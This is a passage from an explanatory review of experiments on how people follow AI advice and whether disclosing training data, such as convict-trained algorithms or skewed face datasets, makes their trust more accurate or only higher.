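In 2023, Krügel and colleagues suggested that users could protect themselves by asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. They later found that giving reasons for advice makes little difference to whether people follow it, which casts some doubt on this suggestion. But if people follow advice to avoid deciding for themselves, a second answer recommending the opposite might help, because they would then have to choose between the two.

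### Does it matter whether people know the adviser is an AI system?

The bridge dilemma results suggest that naming ChatGPT as the source reduced the influence of its advice, although Krügel and colleagues report that the influence was "almost the same" whether or not people knew the source. The reductions were 17, 14 and 5 points in the three comparisons in the table. If participants were spread about evenly across the groups, the combined reduction is an estimated 11 points (95% interval about 3 to 19), or a fifth of the moral adviser's influence. In the switch dilemma, naming ChatGPT made no detectable difference (p = 0.62).

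The researchers had some reason to miss this. The 17-point reduction in the first experiment fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the second, they ran separate comparisons for people advised to push and people advised not to, and neither comparison tests whether the gap between the two groups had narrowed.

So learning that the adviser was a chatbot seems to have made people slightly more cautious about following its advice to push the stranger or spare him. But the analysis covered only people who could later identify both their adviser and its advice, who made up 767 of the 1,851 (41%) in the first experiment. The label presumably had less effect on people who hadn't taken it in, and a real chatbot would have such users too.

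*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), the published version of research on dishonesty by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, found no such caution. Its 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers picked a tenth of them to be paid, from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for a six. Some participants first read advice that encouraged lying, written by either a person or the language model GPT-J. Some of these readers knew which had written it, and the rest knew only that there was a 50–50 chance of either.

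Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 3.99 on average, while those who read GPT-J's advice to lie reported 4.60 if they didn't know its source and 4.62 if they did. The 95% interval for the effect of disclosing the source is −0.25 to 0.29, so disclosure could have removed at most about two-fifths of the advice's effect.

This experiment also disclosed training data, but it didn't test the effect of doing so. People read that GPT-J had learned from a huge collection of English text and then from advice by other participants. Those who knew that GPT-J had written their advice and those who didn't know the source read the same description, so comparing the two groups can't measure its effect.

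The description also omitted the most suspicious fact about the training data, which is that the people who wrote the dishonest examples stood to earn £3 if a reader reported a six. Leib and colleagues could have told some readers this to test whether people resist advice from a model that learned from writers with a motive to mislead them.

Their results also complicate the idea that people follow advice to avoid making a decision themselves. Advice to be honest would have spared them the decision just as well as advice to lie, but it had no effect. The dishonest advice probably gave people an excuse to do something they were already tempted to do. Among participants who knew the source, those advised to lie rated exaggerating a roll as more acceptable than those advised to be honest, by 34 to 26 on a 100-point scale. In the trolley dilemmas, where participants had no money at stake, advice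 influenced them in both directions.

### Do people think machines are competent, or just objective?

People in the 2022 experiments may have trusted the opaque algorithm because they assumed it was competent. That assumption is harder to square with the influence of the convict-trained algorithm, because people had been given a reason to doubt it. They may have doubted the algorithm's morals but not its ability.

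*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that people do separate the two. In its simulation, 428 people worked as drone operators. Some had to deliver gas masks to one of three places, choosing for instance between an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. Others had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone. Each participant made one set of decisions with a human expert and another with an AI expert, and had 30 seconds for each.

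Participants rated the AI expert as more capable than the human (5.66 against 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). On average, 121 people said each moral item did not apply to the AI expert, compared with 45 for the human. Yet participants relied on the two about equally at first and slightly more on the AI expert later. In the last decision, 38% rejected the AI expert's suggestion and 43% rejected the human's.

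If people rely on AI advisers mainly for their ability, a notice that discredits an algorithm's morals may not reduce its influence. But the drone task suited a machine because it involved weighing numbers under time pressure. Skill with probabilities is much less relevant to deciding whether to favour a friend. Both experts also gave sound advice throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they have reason to distrust an AI adviser.

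People may also think more highly of AI systems' moral judgment now. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas as more morally correct and trustworthy than a human expert's. If so, a notice about bad training data would have to overcome people's good opinion of the system's moral judgment as well as its ability.

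Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may also have used the machine heuristic, seeing the AI expert as more objective and less ideological. People who use this heuristic don't assess the particular system's competence, so they have little reason to care whose judgments it learned from. That would explain why learning from convicts did not discredit the algorithm, even though being a convict discredited the human adviser.

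However, telling people that advice came from a machine made it less influential in the bridge dilemma. If people generally see machines as more objective, it should have had the opposite effect. People also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Perhaps the heuristic keeps people from holding a machine's disreputable sources against it, but doesn't make the machine more persuasive than a respectable human. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments measured how strongly participants held the heuristic.

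### Do people fail to resist because they don't notice the influence?

In the first ChatGPT experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. That figure alone proves little, as with the similar answers in the 2022 experiments. But Krügel and colleagues also used these answers to work out what each person believed they would have decided alone. If people knew how the advice had influenced their judgment, those hypothetical judgments would be the same on average whichever advice they had read.

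The judgments people said they would have made without the advice depended on it about as much as their actual judgments did. The exception was people who read a moral adviser's view on the bridge dilemma, who partly allowed for its influence. People who followed ChatGPT mostly seem to have mistaken its opinion for their own. This is stronger evidence of unnoticed influence than the 2022 experiments provided.

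People who think they reached a view alone have no reason to reconsider it, which could explain why a warning about the source fails. But participants answered the question after giving their judgment, and some may just have wanted to be consistent. The experiment also didn't test whether making people aware of the influence would help them resist it.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* proposes that people follow advice first and find reasons for it afterwards. Its main evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated it more plausible (4.31) than people who followed the moral adviser rated the identical text (3.79). The researchers doubt that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, arguing that random assignment should have made the groups alike.

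Random assignment makes the groups alike overall, but the people who choose to follow the advice may still differ between groups. If people respect a chatbot less, they may follow its advice only when it seems especially plausible, and those who follow it would then give higher ratings. Ratings from all participants differed much less between the groups than ratings from those who followed the advice (3.95 against 3.76), which fits this explanation. The data therefore can't show whether people were rationalising.

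### What happens when human advisers disclose a conflict of interest?

Researchers have studied disclosure of human advisers' conflicts of interest for longer than they have studied disclosure about algorithms. A financial adviser might disclose, for example, that she earns a commission on the fund she recommends. This is closer to disclosing training data than labeling advice as AI-generated is, because it gives people a specific reason to doubt the advice. It also shows them which way the advice is likely to be biased. The convict notice didn't, so participants could give the algorithm's advice less weight but couldn't correct for its bias.

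Even with this advantage, disclosure often fails. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest generally don't discount the biased advice enough. Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate, and they have more reason to because they expect people to discount what they say.

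Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase compliance with advice. They paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two prize lotteries after hearing the adviser's recommendation. In a pilot study, 98% of people had preferred lottery A. Some advisers would get their own prize draw only if the chooser picked B. Among choosers paired with these advisers, 42% picked B when the adviser did not disclose this incentive, compared with 76% when the adviser did.

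When a conflicted adviser recommended B, choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They knew the adviser would lose a prize if they refused, so the disclosure came across as a request for a favour. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, identified another source of pressure, the worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure looks like accusing the adviser of bias.

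Neither kind of pressure is likely to make people follow a machine's advice, because a machine has no prize to lose and cannot be offended. Participants in the 2022 experiments also knew that nobody would find out whether they had followed the advice, and Sah and colleagues found that privacy reduces the pressure to comply. People could still feel that pressure when another person passes on a machine's advice. For example, a patient may not want to reject an algorithm's recommendation in front of the doctor who chose it.

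Other problems with disclosure could carry over to machines. People may discount an algorithm's advice too little, as they do with conflicted humans, though their response to the human convict shows that they can discount advice almost completely when the reason is blunt enough. A disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found this with bloggers, and the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A detailed notice about training data could similarly make a system seem well made. Developers, like human advisers, might feel that disclosing a flaw frees them from having to fix it, but these experiments didn't test that.

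Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The convict notice was about as blunt as a notice about training data could be, yet the algorithm still had plenty of influence. A notice about ordinary flaws, such as too few self-employed borrowers in the data, would give users a much subtler reason to doubt the advice.

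### Which explanation fits the evidence best?

The evidence best supports a combination of explanations. People facing a hard moral choice want a way out, which explains why they take advice even without reasons, provided the adviser seems acceptable. They appear to judge a machine more by what they think of machines than by the people it learned from. Either the machine heuristic or assumed competence explains why they followed the convict-trained algorithm so much more than the convict. Unnoticed influence may help the advice stick, but it doesn't explain that difference, since people could also have absorbed the convict's opinion without noticing.

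The experiments can't show whether people follow the advice because of the machine heuristic or because they assume the algorithm is competent, since none combined a notice about bad training data with information about the algorithm's performance. Researchers could test this by telling some people that an algorithm imitated convicts and telling others that it also gave poor advice when tested. If only the second notice reduced the algorithm's influence, people were probably assuming it was competent. If the people who believe most strongly that machines are objective ignored both notices, the heuristic would be the better explanation.

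Varying the difficulty of the moral question would test whether people follow the advice to avoid making a hard decision themselves. If they rejected the convict-trained algorithm on easy questions but followed it on hard ones, they must have understood the notice about its training data well enough to use it.

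## Can users see the flaw when they are shown the training data?

Most people can't see the flaw when it is a pattern across many examples. In experiments with skewed sets of photographs, most participants perceived no bias until they saw the system make biased mistakes. Written descriptions of the data seem to work better for both lay people and engineers, but the studies that found this were small and didn't measure whether participants then relied less on a system's advice.

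### What people see in skewed photographs

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, showed people the training photographs for a prototype AI system that recognises emotions in faces. They made 12 versions of the prototype and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. In the first experiment, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, with few or no exceptions. The second used sets of photographs that left out some groups, for example by showing only white faces in both categories. The third compared five sets of photographs. The table's right-hand column shows what a system could in principle learn from each set.

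| Training photographs | What a system could learn |
|---|---|
| Happy faces white, sad faces Black | Black faces are sad |
| Happy faces Black, sad faces white | White faces are sad |
| All faces white | Nothing about Black faces |
| All faces Black | Nothing about white faces |
| Both races in both categories | Skin colour says nothing about emotion |

If every happy face in the training data is white and every sad face is Black, a system can label all its examples correctly from skin colour alone. It may then label a smiling Black person as sad. Training data with only white faces doesn't link Black faces with sadness, but a system trained on it may classify their expressions less accurately because it had no examples of them.

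In three experiments, researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They generally perceived bias only when the system read white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion, which he considered obvious.

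Participants' answers leave some doubt about whether they missed the pattern in the training data or noticed it but didn't understand its consequences. Someone could see that all the sad faces were Black, assume that the system would ignore skin colour, and answer that it treated everyone equally. The researchers could have separated the two failures by asking participants to estimate what share of the sad faces were Black.

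Chen concludes that people who see biased performance "ignore the training data characteristics". They have some reason to, since a system's mistakes are better evidence of how it treats people than the photographs it learned from. But users can judge performance only when they already know the right answer. Anyone can tell that a smiling face labelled "sad" is a mistake, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and someone who takes advice on a moral dilemma may never find out whether it was good. Users who can't readily check the answers have the greatest need to learn something from the training data.

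Black participants were a partial exception. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white recruits, Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have paid more attention because a system trained on those photographs would misjudge people like them. They may also have met the stereotype before, whereas white participants might see nothing unusual in rows of smiling white faces.

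Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result very well. A system trained only on white faces would probably serve Black users badly too, yet the effect Chen and colleagues highlight concerns the unhappy Black faces. Black participants may have been reacting to an insulting portrayal more than predicting the system's errors. If so, they spotted the problem without needing to know more about machine learning than the white participants did.

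People do respond to some cues about who is in the data. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which signs of racial diversity among the training examples, or among the people who labelled them, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. Perhaps people find a visible mix of faces reassuring but don't become suspicious when a group is missing.

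### Why a pattern is harder to see than a stated fact

The flaw in the skewed sets is that smiling Black faces are missing. Each photograph that is included, such as a smiling white man labelled "happy", is a correct example, so no single photograph reveals the problem. Wrong labels are easier to catch because one smiling face marked "sad" is enough to show the error. This may be why Chen and Sundar, in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, found that labelling quality strongly influenced how credible people judged the data.

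To find the link between race and emotion, a viewer has to sort the faces by both and compare the proportions. Someone who has just read that the system recognises emotions will naturally look at the expressions and may never think to sort by race.

Real datasets are harder to check because they are usually far too large to look through and their patterns are rarely so extreme. Suppose that 60% of the sad faces in a huge dataset are Black, compared with 40% of the happy ones. Someone who looks at 20 random photographs of each kind and counts perfectly still has a 13% chance of finding no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. If the disclosure stated the two percentages, they would not have to count photographs or rely on a small sample.

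The flaw is even easier to see in "trained on convicted criminals", because the reader doesn't have to look for a pattern or know the right proportions, and most people already have a low opinion of convicts' moral judgment. By comparison, a reader told that "89% of the faces are white" has to ask whose faces the system will have to read before seeing the problem.

But a description helps only if its author picks the right facts. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs, 50 of happy white people and 50 of sad Black people. Separate charts of race and emotion would each show an even split. They would look the same for a set with 25 photographs of each combination, which doesn't have this flaw. The author would have to report race and emotion together to reveal the flaw, and someone who knew to do that would probably have noticed it already.

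### What people understand when the data is described

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed descriptions of training data for ordinary users. They adapted datasheets, which record a dataset's origins and contents for developers, into short questions and answers under five headings: how the data was collected, the demographics of the people in it, its recommended uses, its potential issues, and general information. They showed the demographics in bar charts.

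They first interviewed 17 people, 12 of whom had technical backgrounds. All of them liked the idea, and 16 thought such descriptions could affect their trust in a system. Nine knew nothing about fairness problems in machine learning. One reasoned, "Since it is a computer [program], it should be fair", a nearly exact statement of the machine heuristic.

Anik and Bunt then removed three questions, about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, because participants understood the answers but didn't find them very useful. That was sensible design, but users don't always ask for the information that would protect them, and who produced the data can matter a great deal, which was the assumption behind the convict notice.

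In the second study, 27 people read descriptions for four imaginary systems and rated each system after reading its description. Two descriptions, for a system that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, contained obvious warning signs, including small samples, lopsided demographics and earlier problems with the data. The other two, for university admissions and speech recognition, showed fairly balanced data.

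| Rating (possible range) | Median with balanced data | Median with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, Anik calls this "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the quality of the data.

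Anik and Bunt can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the application, because they had no group that rated the systems without descriptions of the data. The training data had warning signs for the bail and facial expression systems, and was balanced for the admissions and speech systems. People might trust an algorithm less with someone's liberty than with recognising a voice, whatever data it was trained on.

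The interviews are better evidence that people used the descriptions. Twenty-two of the 27 people interviewed said the contents had affected their trust, while the other five trusted the systems more just because the descriptions existed. Twelve said the demographics gave them a clear picture of possible biases, and beginners were among those who spotted biases in the charts.

Some participants noticed a fact but misjudged what followed from it. One had assumed that a clever algorithm processed a system's data, and trusted the system less after learning that people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had done it. Paying people to label examples is common and often the only way to get labels. Another participant, one of the study's machine-learning experts, saw that most past applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and predicted that the system would favour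 Canadians. A shortage of foreign applicants would make the system's assessments of them less reliable, but not necessarily too low.

The study's conditions also encouraged careful reading. Anik and Bunt paid each participant $20 and told them to explore the descriptions, because trial runs had shown that people needed some direction. Participants spent an average of 31 minutes reading the four descriptions and answering the questions. The researchers excluded three of the original 30 recruits for not opening every description, so the results, like those of the 2022 experiments, leave out people who are unlikely to read a notice.

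In a later study, *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 participants to critique an automated hiring system. Some read about its training data as questions and answers, and others read about it as a continuous story. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* confirms that both versions contained the same facts. The format could still change which problems people emphasised and how accurate their critiques were. A developer could therefore disclose everything and still leave users with a worse understanding than if it had presented the same facts differently.

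In a 32-person experiment in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), participants preferred detailed descriptions and felt they understood more, but the detail also took more mental effort. Letting them open further details when they wanted them didn't noticeably reduce that effort. A recruiter with forty applications to review may not be willing to put in that effort.

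### Do engineers notice more?

If technical knowledge makes disclosure usable, machine-learning engineers should be good at finding flaws in training data. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 of them, including eight students, a set of 171 photographs and asked them to work on a problem for a fictional jewellery chain. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and later identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 89% showed white people and 71% showed men.

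Eleven of the 23 engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet stating that the data was heavily white and male. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they decided whether and how to use the photographs. Boyd recorded any ethical problems they raised, then interviewed the engineers with increasingly direct questions.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test, calculated from Boyd's counts). Some of the problems were unrelated to the skew, such as whether the people in the photographs had consented to this use. Nearly as many engineers without a datasheet as with one mentioned biased training data while they worked (four and five, respectively).

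Only two of the 23 engineers, one in each group, raised their first concern while looking at the photographs. One engineer without a datasheet knew about bias in facial recognition, having mentioned a project on it before opening the photographs, but on seeing them described the data as "almost uniformly distributed".

Most of the engineers who stayed silent knew of at least one ethical problem. In the interviews, all 12 without a datasheet named one or more, although five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. The only engineer who named none had received a datasheet but not read it. Boyd acknowledges that some engineers may have noticed problems earlier but thought them irrelevant to the job.

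Expertise may help more when a datasheet states a fact without explaining why it matters. One engineer read that the photographs came from a photo-sharing website and worked out that the faces would reflect whoever used the site. A lay reader could easily pass over the same sentence. In three of the six cases where the datasheet prompted an engineer to recognise a problem, the engineer was reading something technical.

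However, the engineers disagreed about what good data would look like. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, others proposed matching the US population, and one suggested matching the population of criminals. Two considered digitally darkening photographs of white people, but one of them rejected the idea because facial features differ too. Even experts who see the skew may not know how much to worry about it or what to do next.

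These studies only weakly support the claim that users need expertise to benefit from disclosure. Boyd compared engineers who had a datasheet with engineers who did not. The experiment did not compare engineers with lay people, so it could show at most that datasheets help engineers. Anik and Bunt compared people with different backgrounds and found that beginners rated the systems and the descriptions much as experts did. But each group had only eight to ten people, so the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than a full standard deviation. Participants also needed only one machine learning course to count as experts, and some beginners turned out to know more than people with computing backgrounds.

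Boyd's engineers also had a different task from most users. They examined the data before anyone built the system, while a recruiter or patient has to decide whether to follow the finished system's advice. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when Boyd thought race and policing might be unusually prominent in people's minds. Engineers working on an ordinary project at another time might notice less.

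### Where the participants in 2022 may have gone wrong

Krügel and colleagues spared their participants most of these difficulties. The notice about convicts stated the flaw outright, so nobody needed to find a pattern or decide what balanced data would contain. Participants who took in the notice but still followed the algorithm must have failed either to understand what it meant for the advice or to act on that understanding.

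People in the photograph experiments looked at biased examples and still expected equal treatment, which makes it plausible that they did not understand what they saw. Sundar's explanation, that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't", is close to the machine heuristic.

In Anik and Bunt's interviews, however, beginners readily inferred the system's faults from the make-up of the data. But they had spent half an hour with the descriptions, and nearly all the researchers' questions were about them. Participants in the 2022 experiments had about five minutes for the whole task, and nobody asked them how the convicts' judgments might affect the advice. They may have been like the engineers who could name a problem as soon as Boyd asked for one. If so, asking them a question before the advice, such as whose moral views the algorithm would reflect, might help them more than a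 course on how algorithms learn.

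## Does training-data information make trust more accurate or only higher?

Training-data information can make trust more accurate when the flaw is obvious, but it often just makes people trust a system more. People who saw that half of a system's training labels were wrong trusted it less than people who saw correct labels. In experiments that compared more information with less, the extra detail mostly led people to follow the system more often, even when it was wrong. People responded more reliably to the system's errors, but only when they could recognize them.

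### What people make of visibly wrong labels

The best case for disclosure comes from the labelling experiment by Chen and Sundar, because participants didn't have to search for the flaw. The researchers introduced 430 people to a prototype that read emotions in faces, and said it had learned from nearly 10,000 photographs labelled by volunteers. Each participant then saw a sample of labelled photographs. A random half of participants saw only correct labels, while the rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with smiling people labelled "sad" and sad people labelled "happy". The errors were hard to miss, and the two groups rated the labels' accuracy at 6.10 and 1.77 respectively on a seven-point scale.

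Participants next rated how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable the training data were, which Chen and Sundar call training data credibility. Correct labels raised this rating by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale, which implies averages of about 5.6 with correct labels and 2.5 without. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants who had labelled some photographs themselves and those who had watched someone else do it.

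Participants then rated their trust in the system. Cognitive trust is the belief that it is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on what it says. To trace how the labels affected trust, Chen and Sundar used a mediation model, which splits an effect into steps. In this case, the labels change how credible people find the data, and credibility changes how much they trust the system:

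indirect effect = effect of correct labels on credibility × change in trust per point of credibility

Correct labels raised credibility by 3.15 points, and each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.63 points more behavioural trust, so the labels raised behavioural trust by about two points through credibility. The indirect effect was 1.46 points for affective trust and 0.66 for cognitive trust.

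The first step is well supported because the researchers randomly assigned the labels. They couldn't randomly assign people's opinions of the data, so the evidence for the second step is weaker. A trusting person might rate both the data and the system highly without one opinion causing the other.

Behavioural trust was also self-reported. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about relying on the system but made no decisions with its help. Everyone saw either correct or wrong labels, so the experiment can't show whether wrong labels lowered trust or correct labels raised it. The difference matters to regulators because a disclosure that only raises trust in good systems doesn't protect people from bad ones.

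### Do good labels protect a biased system's reputation?

Before rating their trust, two-thirds of the participants saw the system classify four faces. Half of them saw it classify all four correctly, and the rest saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. The table shows how much correct labels raised trust by increasing credibility, among participants who had watched someone else do the labelling.

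| What participants saw the system do | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Behavioural trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Misclassify both Black faces | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

Once people had seen the biased errors, correct labels no longer made the system seem more competent. Among people who found the training data highly credible, estimated cognitive trust was 5.62 if they saw no examples and 3.66 if they saw the biased ones. Among those who found the data least credible, it was 3.37 with no examples and 3.53 with the biased ones, so trust after seeing the errors was similarly low regardless of how credible people found the data.

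Behavioural trust, meaning willingness to act on the system's output, was by contrast still 1.39 points higher among people who had seen correct labels, even after the system had misclassified every Black face they saw. The gap was 2.32 points among people who saw no examples, but Chen and Sundar found no significant difference in the effect between the three conditions. According to Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, people's desire to use the system did not fall after they saw it perform in a biased way.

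Chen and Sundar worry that this shows automation bias, a tendency to trust automated systems too much even when they make obvious errors. That may be too harsh, because four faces are not much evidence, and they also suggest that participants may have taken the mistakes for a one-off. A system trained on correct labels is probably better overall than one trained on labels that were half wrong.

However, the errors were direct evidence of how the system treats different races, and users can learn very little about that from correct labels. A Black user would therefore be unwise to treat accurate labels as a reason to rely on the system. The difference between cognitive and behavioural trust could also be partly due to how the researchers measured them. They dropped seven of their 12 cognitive trust statements, and the five they kept were all negative, so a high score meant rejecting criticism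 of the system.

### Can a reassuring cue be a safeguard?

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* tested a cue that is more likely to appear in a real disclosure. Chen and Sundar varied the signs of racial diversity, which made their 597 participants expect more fairness. They also varied whether the system then performed in a biased way, to see whether diversity cues could make people overlook the bias. Their 2023 article cites earlier work by Chen in which people who expected a system to be fair trusted it more even after seeing it perform in a biased way.

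Some extra trust is reasonable, because diverse training data makes some kinds of bias less likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of systems trained on diverse data treat racial groups equally, compared with 50% of other systems. Users would be right to trust a system more after learning that its data is diverse, but that trust would be misplaced for one in five of these systems. Users of those systems would have been better off not knowing about the data, because they would have been more careful.

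People are unlikely to take a missing diversity cue as a warning, since most participants in the photograph experiments did not notice when a racial group was left out. Developers also have little reason to draw attention to missing diversity, so the cue can raise trust but will rarely lower it. A developer could also truthfully call training data racially diverse if all the happy faces were white and all the sad faces were Black.

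Chen and Sundar also tested whether inviting feedback would help. Chen expected people to be more willing to use a biased system if they could help correct it, but she reports in Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* that the invitation made no significant difference. When the system showed no bias, and so deserved more trust, the invitation made people less willing to use it, especially white participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful.

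The 2023 article recommends showing users labelled examples both to help them calibrate their trust and to increase it. The same disclosure serves both goals when the system is good, but the developer of a bad system has to choose between them. A developer who picks the examples can make almost any dataset look well labelled.

### Does more information help people reject bad advice?

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave people a model that nobody should trust. They built it using the records of 20,000 candidates for the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. The model ignored grades and test scores, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting that everyone would pass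 would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others in the training data and the real exam results of three similar candidates. The added information was accurate, but it didn't reveal that the model used only race and gender.

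The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two. By the study's measure, over-reliance was 89% in the third group and 75% in the others. The third group also reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least information (25.3 against 16.8).

The effect on perceived fairness was smaller. The group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races 3.9 out of 7, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule.

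The details about training data may have mattered most, since accuracy statistics alone did not make people agree with the model more often. But no group saw the training data details without the statistics, so the amount of information could also explain the result. Correll and colleagues also chose the details to mislead. They left out measures that would have revealed the model's dependence on race and gender, and showed similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them. Better-chosen facts might have helped participants, but a developer required only to be accurate could produce the same misleading display.

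In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found a similar pattern with information not designed to deceive. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed a larger crowd. Participants answered some questions alone and some with a real system's recommendation. For some recommendations, they were either allowed or required to watch short videos about the system's training data, its design, its accuracy on that kind of question and its output for the current case.

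When participants had to watch the videos, they followed recommendations about crowds eight percentage points more often than when they saw only the recommendation. For recommendations about animals, the increase was 3.7 points and not statistically significant. People who had watched the video about training data while answering a question were significantly more likely to follow wrong advice that looked normal. They also followed correct advice more often, but not significantly so. These comparisons are not fully randomised, because some participants chose which videos to watch.

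Across both tasks, participants followed 71% of the wrong recommendations and 90.5% of the right ones. They used some judgment, but not enough to benefit from the advice. Half the recommendations were wrong, and participants were about 60% accurate with advice, compared with 65% without it.

That loss of accuracy makes the participants look more gullible than they were. The systems were 72% to 93% accurate, but the researchers chose examples with an unusually large share of system errors. Someone who is right about animals 59% of the time is sensible to follow a system she has learned is right at least 72% of the time. She can't know that the experiment contains far more errors than normal use would.

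Participants who watched the accuracy videos trusted a system that was right 72% of the time about as much as one that was right 93% of the time. The videos also failed to improve participants' accuracy when a system had very low confidence in its answer. After watching a video about the system's output, some participants who did well on a maths and logic test rejected more of these low-confidence recommendations, but those with lower scores tended to accept more of them. If people trust a system more after watching a video about it, whether the system is 72% or 93% accurate, the video has reassured them without giving them much information.

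Suresh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which fake extra information made people agree with a system's recommendations more often. This is strong evidence that an explanation can persuade people just by being there. But other research that Suresh and colleagues cite found that too much information can reduce trust, especially when a system's output conflicts with what people expected.

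Generic disclaimers may also raise trust without making it more accurate, but the evidence is limited. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people, most of them highly educated men, who read short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs included a disclaimer. For AI, it said that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". One respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

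A few comments like this can't show that disclaimers generally raise trust. The study mainly tested disclaimers by asking people how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and their average rating was 3.12 out of five even when there was no disclaimer. The highest average, for a bold disclaimer at the end, was only 3.40, and the differences between placements were not significant. People apparently can't report this influence accurately, so the study is weak evidence on whether the disclaimers worked.

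### Do people learn more from seeing errors?

People might respond better to a system's mistakes than to facts about how it was made. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for.

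In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or for the wrong answer in all four. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth question was always one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Instead of discussions, another group saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

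| Form of advice | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant right the first four times | Assistant wrong the first four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Far fewer people followed the assistant when they could see that it had been wrong, but four wrong answers in a row did not protect people who couldn't see the errors. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.

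However, among people whose assistant had been right four times, 67% of those who learned the answers then followed its bad advice, compared with 38% of those who didn't learn them. People could see from the feedback how accurate the assistant had been so far, but not that its next answer would be wrong. Feedback made their trust more accurate on average but increased their over-reliance on this question.

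Feedback also had less effect when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence on the fifth question, and 61% changed their answer on the assistant's advice even after seeing it make four mistakes. People usually ask for advice because they are unsure, so this result may be closer to everyday use.

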